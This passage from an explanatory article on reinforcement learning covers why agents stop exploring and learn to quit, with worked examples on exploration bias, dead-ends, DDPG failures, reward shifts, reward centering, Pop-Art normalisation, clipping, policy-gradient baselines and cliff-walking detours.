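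Irpan thinks most strange behaviour comes from poor exploration rather than clever exploitation of the reward. An agent that explores too much collects useless data, and one that explores too little "burns in" whatever it found early. He describes a simulated robot arm whose random starting weights made it push its joints with nearly maximum force, so it was soon spinning rapidly. In that run, it never took the several exploratory actions in a row needed to slow down and do something else.

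### The hot stove effect

The same loop occurs in people and organisations. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Learners repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they discover when they have overestimated an option because they choose it again, but they stop choosing options they underestimate and never find out they were wrong.

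As a result, learners are biased against both risky options and new ones, and chasing sheep is both. A risky option may give bad early results by chance, and a new option may look worse at first than it is.

Bad luck alone can make the wolf quit. Suppose it already catches a sheep in 30% of its 30-second chases. Chasing then has an expected return of 0, which is better than the boulder. But if the wolf judges by its first four chases, there is a 24% chance that it catches nothing, estimates the value of chasing at −3 and gives up. A wolf that catches two sheep in four chases overestimates the value of chasing, but it keeps chasing, so its estimate comes down.

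A beginner's low estimate, by contrast, may accurately reflect its present skill. A larger sample would correct the unlucky wolf's estimate, but repeating the same clumsy chase would only confirm the beginner's. The beginner needs practice that makes it better at chasing.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can become biased against an option by trying it less often after poor results, even without dropping it completely. In the paper's example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen to estimate the option's mean. These estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one.

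The bias arises because the first payoffs count for more in the final average when fewer payoffs follow. Suppose the first two payoffs are equally likely to average +1 or −1. If they average +1 and ten more follow, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1 and only one more follows, the expected final average is −2/3.

For a first sample of k payoffs, followed by h more after an average above zero and l more otherwise, the expected final estimate is

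$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias is proportional to σ, so at σ = 5 the average estimate falls to −0.705. With h smaller than l, the bias would be positive.

Denrell proves that the downward bias holds for any payoff distribution if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The bias also holds for learners who give recent payoffs more weight by moving their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff. Temporal-difference learning uses an update of the same form.

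Even an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with accurate beliefs about how good options tend to be and updates them correctly, doesn't entirely escape the effect. Such learners have no bias on average, but when both the payoffs and the starting beliefs follow normal distributions, most of them end up with estimates below the average they started from. A minority with high estimates balances them out.

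Algorithms that explore deliberately can also underestimate their options. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) examines standard methods for choosing repeatedly among several options, including one that picks at random 10% of the time. Its theoretical analysis finds that the estimate for each option is too low on average. In its simulations, the algorithms were less likely to retry an option they had greatly underestimated.

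Kuang (2019), in *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how often a run of early failures makes a learner abandon something worthwhile. The learner faces a fixed set of positive and negative rewards in random order, with k times as many positive ones. It gives up as soon as the negatives equal or outnumber the positives. The probability of giving up before the end is

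$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

When positive rewards are twice as common as negative ones, the error rate is 67%. One third of all sequences start with a negative reward, so the learner quits at once. Each of these has a mirror image, up to its first tie, that starts with a positive reward and reaches the same tie, which adds another third. The error rate is still 33% when positive rewards are five times as common, and falls to 20% only when they are nine times as common. Kuang's learner abandons the whole activity, while the wolf ends one episode and starts another, but early failures have too much influence on what both do next.

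Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning reduces the hot stove effect because the learner doesn't abandon an option so quickly. But it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. If the sheep are too fast to catch, a wolf that has to keep chasing them will keep losing points.

### How long a random search takes

The loop starts because early successes are rare, sometimes extremely rare when rewards are sparse. The agent has to reach the goal by accident at least once before the rewards can guide it.

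Suppose the robot starts at the closed end of a corridor, with a door N steps away. It steps forward or back with equal probability, and a step back into the end wall leaves it where it is. On average it needs N(N + 1) steps to reach the door, because backward steps undo its progress. For a door 50 steps away, that is 2,550 steps, which a simulator can run in a moment.

Now suppose that open stairwells line the corridor and the robot has a third action, a step sideways, which makes it fall and ends the episode. It chooses each action with probability 1/3. The distance to the door is the same as before, but the search takes far longer:

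| Distance to the door | Average steps without stairwells | Average episodes with stairwells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 30 | 89 |
| 10 steps | 110 | 10,946 |
| 20 steps | 420 | About 166 million |
| 50 steps | 2,550 | About 6 × 10²⁰ |

Every ten extra steps multiply the number of episodes by about 15,000. With stairwells, a mistake sends the robot back to the start instead of setting it back a little, so it has to avoid falling on every step of a single run.

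The table describes a robot that keeps acting at random until it finds the door, but a learning robot changes its behaviour as it goes. If it receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step and no further penalty for falling, it learns from thousands of episodes only that longer walks lose more. The algorithm then makes an immediate fall more likely, which further reduces the chance of reaching the door.

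### Dead-ends

An agent can also make a fatal mistake long before the episode ends. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies states from which failure is already certain. For example, a driver whose car is sliding towards a cliff can still turn the wheel, but nothing will prevent the fall.

Fatemi and colleagues call a terminal state undesired if it prevents the agent from achieving the maximum return. They call a state a dead-end if every possible course of action from it leads to an undesired terminal state within a finite number of steps. The agent receives a signal when it enters the terminal state but not when it enters the dead-end, so it may keep exploring for many steps after failure has become unavoidable.

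The "bridge effect" is the combination of many dead-ends and distant positive rewards. The agent is like someone trying to cross a long, narrow bridge by walking at random, so ordinary exploration can take too many training steps to be practical.

Their remedy is to limit how often the agent explores an action according to how likely that action is to doom it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - P(\text{dead-end or undesired ending} \mid s, a)$$

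The left side is the probability of choosing action a in state s. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may choose it at most 10% of the time. To estimate these risks, the agent learns a separate value function whose only reward is −1 for reaching an undesired terminal state. Without discounting, an action that is certain to lead to failure has a value of −1, so the agent may never choose it.

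In the stairwell corridor, this rules out the sideways step. The robot first learns about the stairwells near its starting point, which lets it walk further and learn about the next ones. Once it knows about them all, it takes an average of 110 steps to find a door 10 steps away, rather than 10,946 episodes. The method also suits the wolf's problem because time penalties don't enter the separate value function, so hitting the boulder counts as a failure however much penalty the wolf expects from chasing.

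*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a similar idea to find the points at which a bad choice may become irreversible. It demonstrates the method on a grid with "death gates" and "life gates", using one value function with a reward of −1 for reaching a death gate and another with a reward of +1 for reaching a life gate. In a dead-end, their exact values are −1 and 0, respectively. Training stopped early, so the estimates contained errors, but cutoffs of −0.7 and 0.7 still separated most dead-ends from the other states. The states just before a dead-end are the most useful to flag because they may offer the last chance to avoid it.

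### When finding the reward is not enough

An agent may also fail even if it regularly finds the reward. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) shows this with a task that seems hard to fail. The agent starts at position zero on a line and can move up to 0.1 in either direction. Any move to the left of zero earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to move. It trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses an action in each state and a critic that estimates the value of any action in that state. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the actor's action would affect the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor to shift its action in the direction that raises the estimate.

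With its usual random exploration, DDPG solved the task in only 94% of runs. Matheron and colleagues then made the agent take a completely random action on 10% of steps, which gave it at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps, even though their training data continued to include rewarded moves.

These failures develop in three stages:

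1. Before the agent finds any reward, meaningless updates push the actor to an extreme. In the failed runs, it always moves right by the maximum amount.
2. The critic learns that moving left of zero is worth 1 and that every other action is worth 0, because the actor would continue moving right afterwards. Its estimates form two flat levels with a sudden drop between them.
3. At the actor's chosen action, a small change makes no difference to the critic's estimate. The algorithm has no direction in which to move the actor, so the actor stays where it is and the critic has nothing new to learn.

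An early reward prevents this. In 63% of runs, the agent found the reward within 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% when the first reward took more than 50 steps, and 87% when it took more than 1,600.

Matheron and colleagues also tried using the optimal policy to collect all new data after 20,000 steps, but runs that were already stuck stayed stuck. Better data could not help because the algorithm adjusted the actor using only the slope of the critic's estimate at the action the actor itself would choose, and that slope was zero.

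Changing the algorithm did help. One modified version sampled 100 actions and trained the actor towards the one with the highest estimated value. Its success rate quickly reached 100%, as did that of Soft Actor-Critic, whose actor samples actions from a learned distribution and so takes into account actions other than the most likely one.

The mathematical argument predicts far more failures than occurred. The actor drifted to the right in about half of all runs, but only 1% failed, because a neural network usually smooths the drop between the two levels into a slope that the actor can climb. The modified algorithm also outperformed DDPG on sparse-reward versions of two simulated robot tasks. Matheron and colleagues take this as a sign that the deadlock occurs there too, although other kinds of failure make its contribution hard to measure.

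Before adding more exploration, a designer should check whether the stored experience already contains rewards. If it does, the problem may be how the algorithm uses them.

### Ways to break the loop

A demonstration gives the agent a success that it would otherwise have to find by accident. One recorded walk through the 20-step stairwell corridor replaces a search of about 166 million episodes. But demonstrations may do nothing if they arrive after DDPG has settled on a bad policy, as the experiment with perfect play shows. They are more likely to help at the start of training, or with an algorithm that can learn from actions far from those its current policy would choose.

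A curriculum starts with easy versions of the task and gradually makes them harder. The robot could begin one step from the door, where a random action takes it through with probability 1/3. Once it has learned to step forward, training moves its starting point back by one step. At each stage it has to find only one new step by chance, because it has already learned the rest. For the 20-step corridor, about 60 episodes are enough to produce one success at every distance. Learning takes more than one success per stage, but the total number of episodes grows in proportion to the length of the corridor rather than exponentially.

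Designers can also phase in other demands, such as smooth motion. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a robot to grasp moving objects with a curriculum that raises the difficulty and the required smoothness together. They also use rewards that depend on the stage of the task.

The wolf's time penalty could have followed a similar schedule, starting at 0.03 per second and rising to 0.1 once the wolf caught sheep in well over 20% of its chases. At 0.03, the penalty for a failed 30-second chase totals 0.9, which is less than the penalty of 1 for hitting the boulder, so even a wolf that never catches a sheep does better by chasing than by running into the boulder. A larger boulder penalty would also stop the wolf from running into the boulder, but large penalties can make an agent stand still instead.

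Goal relabelling turns failures into successes at other goals. If the robot walks seven steps and then falls, the algorithm stores the walk a second time as a successful attempt to reach the position of the seventh step. The policy takes the goal as an input, so it can learn to reach nearby positions first and then apply that skill to more distant ones. But relabelling doesn't change the rewards for the original goal. Until the policy is good enough to reach the door, step penalties can still make falling the better choice.

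An exploration bonus rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and usually shrinks with each visit. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.3 for each new position, the robot gains a net 0.2 whenever it walks somewhere new. This gives it a reason to keep walking before it has ever found the door. The gain disappears as the positions become familiar, so a robot that hasn't found the door by then may start falling again. The bonus can also attract the robot to an unfamiliar stairwell if the designer counts the fall as a new state. Irpan wrote in 2018 that several such methods helped in some environments, but that he knew of none that worked consistently in all of them.

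## How the offset and scale of rewards change learning

The "painful" and "sparse" grids of De Asis and colleagues have the same optimal policy, but an agent may find the exit much sooner in one than in the other. Learning starts from arbitrary value estimates. The offset of the rewards determines how far those estimates are from the true values, and their scale determines how large each correction is.

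### A shift moves the starting point

In a task that never ends, adding b to every reward changes the value of every action by the same amount:

$$Q_b(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. An untrained neural network usually outputs values near zero, whatever the rewards are. As Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, point out, shifting the rewards by b is therefore equivalent to leaving them alone and starting every estimate at −b/(1 − γ).

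With a reward offset of b = −0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the true values fall by 10. Values that lay between 0 and 3 now lie between −10 and −7, while the estimates still start near 0. Starting with estimates above the true values is called optimistic initialisation. Whenever the agent tries an action, the algorithm lowers that action's estimate. Untried actions keep their high estimates, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate keeps trying new ones.

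A shift of +0.1 has the opposite effect. The true values now lie between 10 and 13, so the agent's estimate for any action it tries rises above its estimates for untried actions, and it repeats those it has already tried.

Optimistic estimates make the agent try an action before it has any experience of it, whereas an exploration bonus reaches the agent only after it has visited a new state. However, optimistic estimates can take many updates to correct. Suppose they start at zero, every reward is −0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the algorithm updates all the estimates together. They fall to −0.1 after one pass, −0.199 after two and −6.3 after a hundred, and come within 1 of their final values after about 230. With a shift of −1, they take about 460 passes to come that close, so a larger shift can keep the agent exploring long after it has found a good route.

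The argument applies most directly when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for each action in each state. In a neural network, lowering one estimate also lowers the estimates for similar actions, including untried ones. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates stay near zero for actions far from anything the agent has experienced, and they consider this a mild assumption.

### Experiments with shifted rewards

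Sun and colleagues first tested the idea on mazes, with the start in one corner and a reward of +1 in the opposite corner. They used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In mazes of size 2, 5 and 10, learning with a negative shift differed little from learning with occasional random actions. In mazes of size 15 and 20, where random actions seldom reach the goal, the agent learned efficiently only with a negative shift or a bonus for rarely visited states.

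They then tested reward shifts on simulated robots using TD3, a successor to DDPG. Their version trains three value networks on the same experience, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picks one at random to guide the policy in each episode. It outperformed ordinary TD3 on all five robots. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot for which good agents earn about 5 per step, a shift of −5 improved final performance by 60%, while a shift of +5 slowed learning and led to a worse final policy.

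The same reasoning explains why an exploration bonus can make results worse. Random network distillation gives a bonus in unfamiliar states. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts like a positive shift and makes untried actions look worse than they are. Adding this bonus to DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, worsened results on each of five sparse-reward tasks. Subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive made it helpful.

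Positive shifts are useful in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Because it can't test its estimates, it can overvalue actions that the recordings don't contain. Sun and colleagues added 8 to every reward in most of their offline tasks, which raises the value of an endless episode by 800 at γ = 0.99. Positive shifts improved two standard offline algorithms, and negative shifts made them worse. The best size varied, with +1 working better than +8 on one dataset and +50 working better than +8 on another.

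Researchers don't yet have a theory of how large a shift should be. In the sparse-reward tasks, Sun and colleagues tried shifts from −0.05 to −10. Shifts between −1 and −2.5 sped up learning considerably, while the most extreme ones led to too much exploration.

### Goal rewards and step penalties

Starting estimates can matter far more than they did in these experiments. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalising each action, or raising the initial estimates, is enough to keep an agent with no initial knowledge from needing exponentially many steps to find a goal. Earlier researchers had concluded that this required special exploration methods.

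*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) illustrates the problem with a chain of n states. The agent starts at one end, and the goal is at the other. In every state between them, one action moves the agent forward and another sends it back to the start.

If the only reward is +1 at the goal and all estimates start at zero, every update before the first success replaces a zero with a zero. The estimates contain no record of what the agent has tried, so the best it can do is choose at random. The average number of steps to the goal is then

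$$3 \cdot 2^{\,n-2} - 2$$

This is 766 steps for 10 states, 786,430 for 20 and about 805 million for 30.

With a reward of −1 per step, the estimates start changing immediately. Suppose there is no discounting and each update replaces the old estimate. The agent's first step lowers the estimate at the start to −1. If it then goes back from the second state, the estimate for going back becomes −2, the sum of −1 for the step and the start's estimate of −1. On its next visit to the second state, the agent goes forward because the estimate for going forward is still 0.

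Koenig proves that the number of steps needed to reach the goal for the first time then grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of states. The proof covers any task with predictable moves in which the goal always stays reachable and the number of actions grows no faster than n². Doubling the number of states from 10 to 20 multiplies this bound by eight, but it multiplies the number of steps the random search needs in the chain by about a thousand.

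Keeping the +1 at the goal and starting all other estimates at 1 gives the same guarantee. Koenig converts one agent's estimates into the other's after every step to prove that the two agents always choose the same actions if they break ties the same way.

Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in two robot arm tasks, reaching a position and pushing an object to one. The usual reward is −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 afterwards. Changing this to 0 and +1 made learning much slower, even with goal relabelling.

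Koenig's guarantee doesn't extend to tasks with random outcomes. In those tasks, an unlucky result can cause the hot stove effect, which Koenig calls "sticking".

### Why a step penalty can also make an agent quit

A step penalty guides the agent through Koenig's chain, where the agent cannot stop the penalties by failing. In the stairwell corridor, a step penalty made the robot throw itself down the stairs because the fall ended the penalties.

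In the chain, going back to the start leads to more penalties, so the estimate for going back keeps decreasing. Falling into the stairwell ends the episode, so the estimate for falling stops at −0.1, the penalty for the last step. The formula b/(1 − γ) applies only when the agent can't end the episode.

Suppose the door is 20 steps away and brings a reward of 3. At γ = 0.99, walking straight to it has a return of 0.66, so walking is optimal. At first, the optimistic estimates work as they do in the chain, and the robot tries every action near the start. Once it has tried everything at the second position, however, the best estimate there is −0.1, for falling. The estimate for stepping forward from the first position is then

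$$-0.1 + 0.99 \times (-0.1) = -0.199$$

Falling immediately has a better estimate, −0.1. Unless the robot happens to reach the door during its first few episodes, it stops exploring and falls every time.

A step penalty therefore speeds up the search when the episode has a fixed length or can end only in success. If a fall also ends the episode, giving the fall a terminal value of −10, as De Asis and colleagues' method prescribes, keeps the robot exploring.

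This also makes some of Sun and colleagues' results harder to interpret. A fall ends the episode in the usual versions of Humanoid and of Hopper and Walker, two robots in their offline tests. In such tasks, a positive shift both adds a survival bonus and makes the starting estimates pessimistic, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Subtracting the average reward

In a task that never ends, a designer can remove the offset altogether. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a standard result that splits the value of a state under a policy π into two parts:

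$$v(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s)$$

The first part depends only on r(π), the average reward per step, so it is the same for every state. The second part measures how much better or worse a state is than average, which is all the agent needs to choose between actions.

The part of the value that all states share can be much larger than the differences between them. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent cycles through three states and receives +3 on one of the three moves, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network has to learn the shared 100 as well as differences of 1 or 2. Subtracting the shared 100 leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

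Reward centering keeps a running estimate of the average reward, subtracts it from each reward and learns from the result. After each reward R, the simplest version updates the estimate by

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(R - \bar R)$$

where β sets how quickly it changes. This measures the average for the policy the agent is following, which may differ from the policy it is learning about. A second version corrects for the difference by using the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current value estimate, in place of R − R̄.

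Naik and colleagues tested reward centering on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs from a queue and earns more for accepting those with higher priority. At γ = 0.99, the learned values had a typical size of 267.91 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, they had a typical size of 1,434.47 without centering and 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as γ approached 1, while the centered version did not.

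They also created versions of the task with −8, −4, 4 or 8 added to every reward. The best policy was the same in every version, but ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates, while centered Q-learning behaved almost identically. Wan and colleagues tested centering with deep learning algorithms and report average gains in reward per step of about 9% to 158% on simulated robot tasks without episodes.

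Centering also removes the exploration that a negative shift produces. Once the running average reflects the shift, the shift no longer makes untried actions look better.

Reward centering is unsuitable for tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward 0, so wandering forever is as good as walking straight to the goal.

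### How one large penalty dominates learning

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of updates. Many algorithms minimise the squared difference between an estimate and its target, so they adjust the estimate in proportion to that difference.

Suppose a robot's estimates are usually off by 1, but once in a thousand steps it crashes and the estimate is off by 1,000. The crash accounts for 99.9% of the total squared error, and its update is about as large as all the others combined. Because a neural network uses the same weights for many states, this update also disturbs estimates unrelated to crashing.

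The problem is worse in the network's lower layers. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that updates there grow with the square of the target's size. Larger targets lead to both larger errors and larger weights in the top layer, so doubling the targets makes the lower-layer updates four times as large.

In their simplest experiment, a network was trained to read binary numbers and output their values. Most targets were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. With ordinary training, the best learning rate was small enough to limit the damage from the rare large target, but so small that the network barely improved on the others. With a method that adjusted to the size of the targets, the best learning rate was ten times higher.

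*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) shows that changing the scale of rewards can completely stop an agent from learning. The paper tested A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, on Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects. It compared A2C with a version that includes Pop-Art, van Hasselt and colleagues' normalisation method, using 12 random seeds for each condition.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
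|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Random play scores near 0. Pop-Art restored the agent's performance when the rewards were too large but not when they were too small.

### What clipping hides

The early Atari agents avoided large updates by clipping rewards. DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari games with the same training settings, treated every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. Clipping can change which policy is best, unlike multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

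Van Hasselt and colleagues report that in Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so two pellets become worth more than any ghost. In games like this, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of size. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider this a good rule of thumb for Atari, but not for tasks in general.

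Clipping would have given the wolf from the ChinAI newsletter a higher return for running straight into a boulder than for a 30-second chase that was certain to succeed. The penalties of 0.1 per second and 1 for hitting a boulder would stay the same, but the reward for catching a sheep would fall from 10 to 1. The chase would then have a return of −2, compared with −1 for hitting the boulder.

Clipping also hides differences between penalties. If a robot gets −1 for brushing against a wall and −100 for hitting a person, both count as −1 after clipping.

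### Normalising without changing the task

Pop-Art keeps the original rewards and rescales the targets that the network learns from. It tracks their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network on

$$\frac{\text{target} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ to recover a value in the original units. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the final layer so that these recovered values stay the same. Otherwise, one unusual target would alter every estimate.

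Unlike reward centering, Pop-Art's subtraction of μ is safe in tasks that end, because it does not change the value of ending an episode. Pop-Art computes each target from the original rewards, including the zero that follows a terminal state, and adds μ back afterwards.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two DQN agents on 57 Atari games, one trained with clipped rewards and the other with unclipped rewards and Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 of the games, and the median difference in score was only 0.4%. The agents' behaviour differed much more than their scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, which the clipped agent valued no more than pellets.

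In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it scored more in the long run because its strategy was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Clipping had hidden the problem with this short horizon, which appeared once the agent learned from the true rewards.

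Normalisation matters more when one agent has to learn many tasks at once. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 110% of human performance with reward clipping and 101% without it. Without Pop-Art, the median was about 60% with clipping and close to zero without it.

By 2021, target compression had become the dominant way for Atari agents to handle unclipped rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agent57, a leading agent, used it. Target compression applies a function that shrinks large values much more than small ones. A square root, for example, would turn 25 and 1,600 into 5 and 40, so a ghost would still be worth more than a pellet but would no longer swamp the updates.

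Clipping is still used, partly because it works well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that it produced a higher mean score than the alternatives it compared. Outside Atari, many implementations of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. This keeps the sign of every reward, so it doesn't turn an incentive to continue into an incentive to end the episode. Subtracting the mean reward as well could reverse the incentive in any task that the agent can end.

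### Baselines and early commitment

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After the agent takes an action a and receives a return G, the basic update to the policy's parameters θ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where α is the step size and B is a number called the baseline. The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. If the return is above the baseline, the action's probability goes up, and if it is below, the probability goes down.

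The baseline does not change the average update. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so the contributions of B cancel out when averaged over all the actions the agent might take. Designers usually choose a baseline to reduce the random variation between updates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline also affects how quickly the agent commits to an action.

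Chung and colleagues' simplest example has two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the reward minus the baseline is 2 for the better action and 1 for the worse. Both are positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it tries, including the worse one. They ran this 100 times with each of three step sizes, using natural policy gradient, which makes larger adjustments for less likely actions. The agent settled on the worse action in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

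With a baseline of 0.5, the differences are 0.5 and −0.5. Trying the better action makes it more likely, and trying the worse action makes it less likely, so every update favors the better action.

Subtracting a baseline of −1 from rewards of 1 and 0 has the same effect as using rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. Without a baseline, positive rewards make an agent more likely to repeat the actions it has just taken, and negative rewards make it less likely to. As in Q-learning, a positive shift favours familiar actions and a negative one favours exploration, but here this happens because of the direction of the updates rather than the initial estimates.

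Reducing random variation doesn't guarantee a better result. In a second example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent starts with only about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best one. Chung and colleagues started from the baseline with the least variation and raised or lowered it by 0.5, two changes that increase the variation equally. All 15 runs found the best action with the higher baseline, but some settled on the action worth 0.7 with the lower one. Even the baseline with the least variation sometimes led to the wrong action, because it could fall below 0.7 and so reinforce the second-best action.

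A common baseline is the value of the current state, which is the average return from that state under the current policy. All of Chung and colleagues' runs with this baseline found the best action, although sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline can guarantee that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy, and attributes this more to making updates less aggressive than to reducing variation. Some methods for training language models similarly use the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline.

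An agent can still learn to quit when it has a good baseline. Suppose the wolf chases sheep in half of its episodes and runs into a boulder in the other half, and that it catches a sheep in 5% of its 30-second chases. Its average return is −1.75, which serves as the baseline. Running into a boulder returns 0.75 more than the baseline, a failed chase 1.25 less and a successful chase 8.75 more. A success counts seven times as much as a failure, but failures are 19 times as common, so the wolf becomes less likely to chase. Changing the baseline wouldn't alter this trend, because the baseline doesn't affect the average update.

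## Large penalties: detours, standing still and delay

A boulder penalty of 50 would have stopped the wolf from killing itself, but it wouldn't have taught it to catch sheep. If a large penalty deters an agent from quitting, the agent may instead do something just as far from what the designer wanted.

### A detour around the cliff

Cliff walking is a grid task in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. The grid is 12 squares wide and four high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Every move has a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff has −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode continues after a fall, so the agent can't use the cliff to end it early.

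The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. A route along the top of the grid takes 17. An agent that never makes a wrong move does best on the shorter route whether the penalty for falling is 100 or a million, because it never falls and a total reward of −13 is better than −17.

A learning agent, however, sometimes tries moves that look worse to find out what they lead to. In Sutton and Barto's example, it picks a random direction on 10% of steps. With four directions, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in the cliff. This adds an expected loss of 2.5 to the 1 lost for the step itself. Moving one row up takes two extra moves and removes this risk from ten steps. The last column below gives the approximate average return when 10% of moves are random.

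| Route | Moves | Moves made next to the cliff | Return with no random moves | Average return with 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 11 | −13 | −46 to −50 |
| One row further up | 15 | 1 | −15 | −21 |
| Along the top | 17 | 1 | −17 | −22 |

(The figure for the edge depends on whether the agent goes back to the edge after straying upwards.)

Whether an agent learns to take the detour depends on the algorithm. SARSA, another form of temporal-difference learning, differs from Q-learning only in the target towards which it moves an estimate. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state:

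$$R + \gamma \max_a Q(S', a)$$

SARSA uses the action A′ that the agent really takes next, even if it is a random one:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(S', A')$$

Suppose the agent steps right, onto a square beside the cliff. Q-learning values that move by the best next action, which is to step right again. A fall lowers the estimate for stepping down, but that is never the best action, so the estimates for walking along the edge don't change. SARSA values the move by the action the agent actually takes next. In about one update in 40, that action is the step into the cliff, whose value is around −120. Those updates lower the estimate of every move that leads along the edge.

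In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the values of the route along the cliff edge, but its agent occasionally fell off. It therefore collected less reward during training than the SARSA agent, which learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The edge route is better for an agent that will stop exploring after training, while the longer route is better for one that will keep making random moves. If the designer gradually reduces the random moves to zero, both algorithms eventually learn the edge route.

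A detour is worth taking if the risk it removes is greater than the cost of the extra moves. If it takes n extra moves at a cost of c each and avoids m exposed steps, and the agent moves at random with probability ε, the condition is roughly

$$m \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \cdot P > n\,c$$

where P is the penalty for falling. This leaves out the walk back from the start. For the cliff, with m = 10, n = 2 and c = 1, a penalty of about 8 is enough to justify moving one row up at ε = 0.1. With the penalty at 100, the detour stops being worthwhile once ε drops below about 0.8%.

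Larger penalties lead to wider detours. One row up from the edge, the agent falls only if it makes two bad moves in a row, a 1 in 1,600 chance at each step. At a penalty of 100, that risk is too small to justify the two extra moves needed to take the top row, but at a penalty of 500, the top row has the better average return.

The difference between the two algorithms disappears if the wrong moves come from the environment, because Q-learning leaves out only the agent's own exploration. In Russell and Norvig's 4×3 grid, the agent can slip sideways whichever move it chooses, and Q-learning would account for those slips because they affect which state comes next.

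### Standing still when movement costs something

An agent that takes a detour still reaches the goal. If the penalty applies to the agent's own movements, the agent can also avoid it entirely by standing still.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, study this in continuous Mountain Car, a standard test task. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. Reaching the flag brings a reward of 100. On every step the car also pays for energy, with a reward of

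$$-0.1\,a^2$$

where a is its acceleration, between −1 and 1. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

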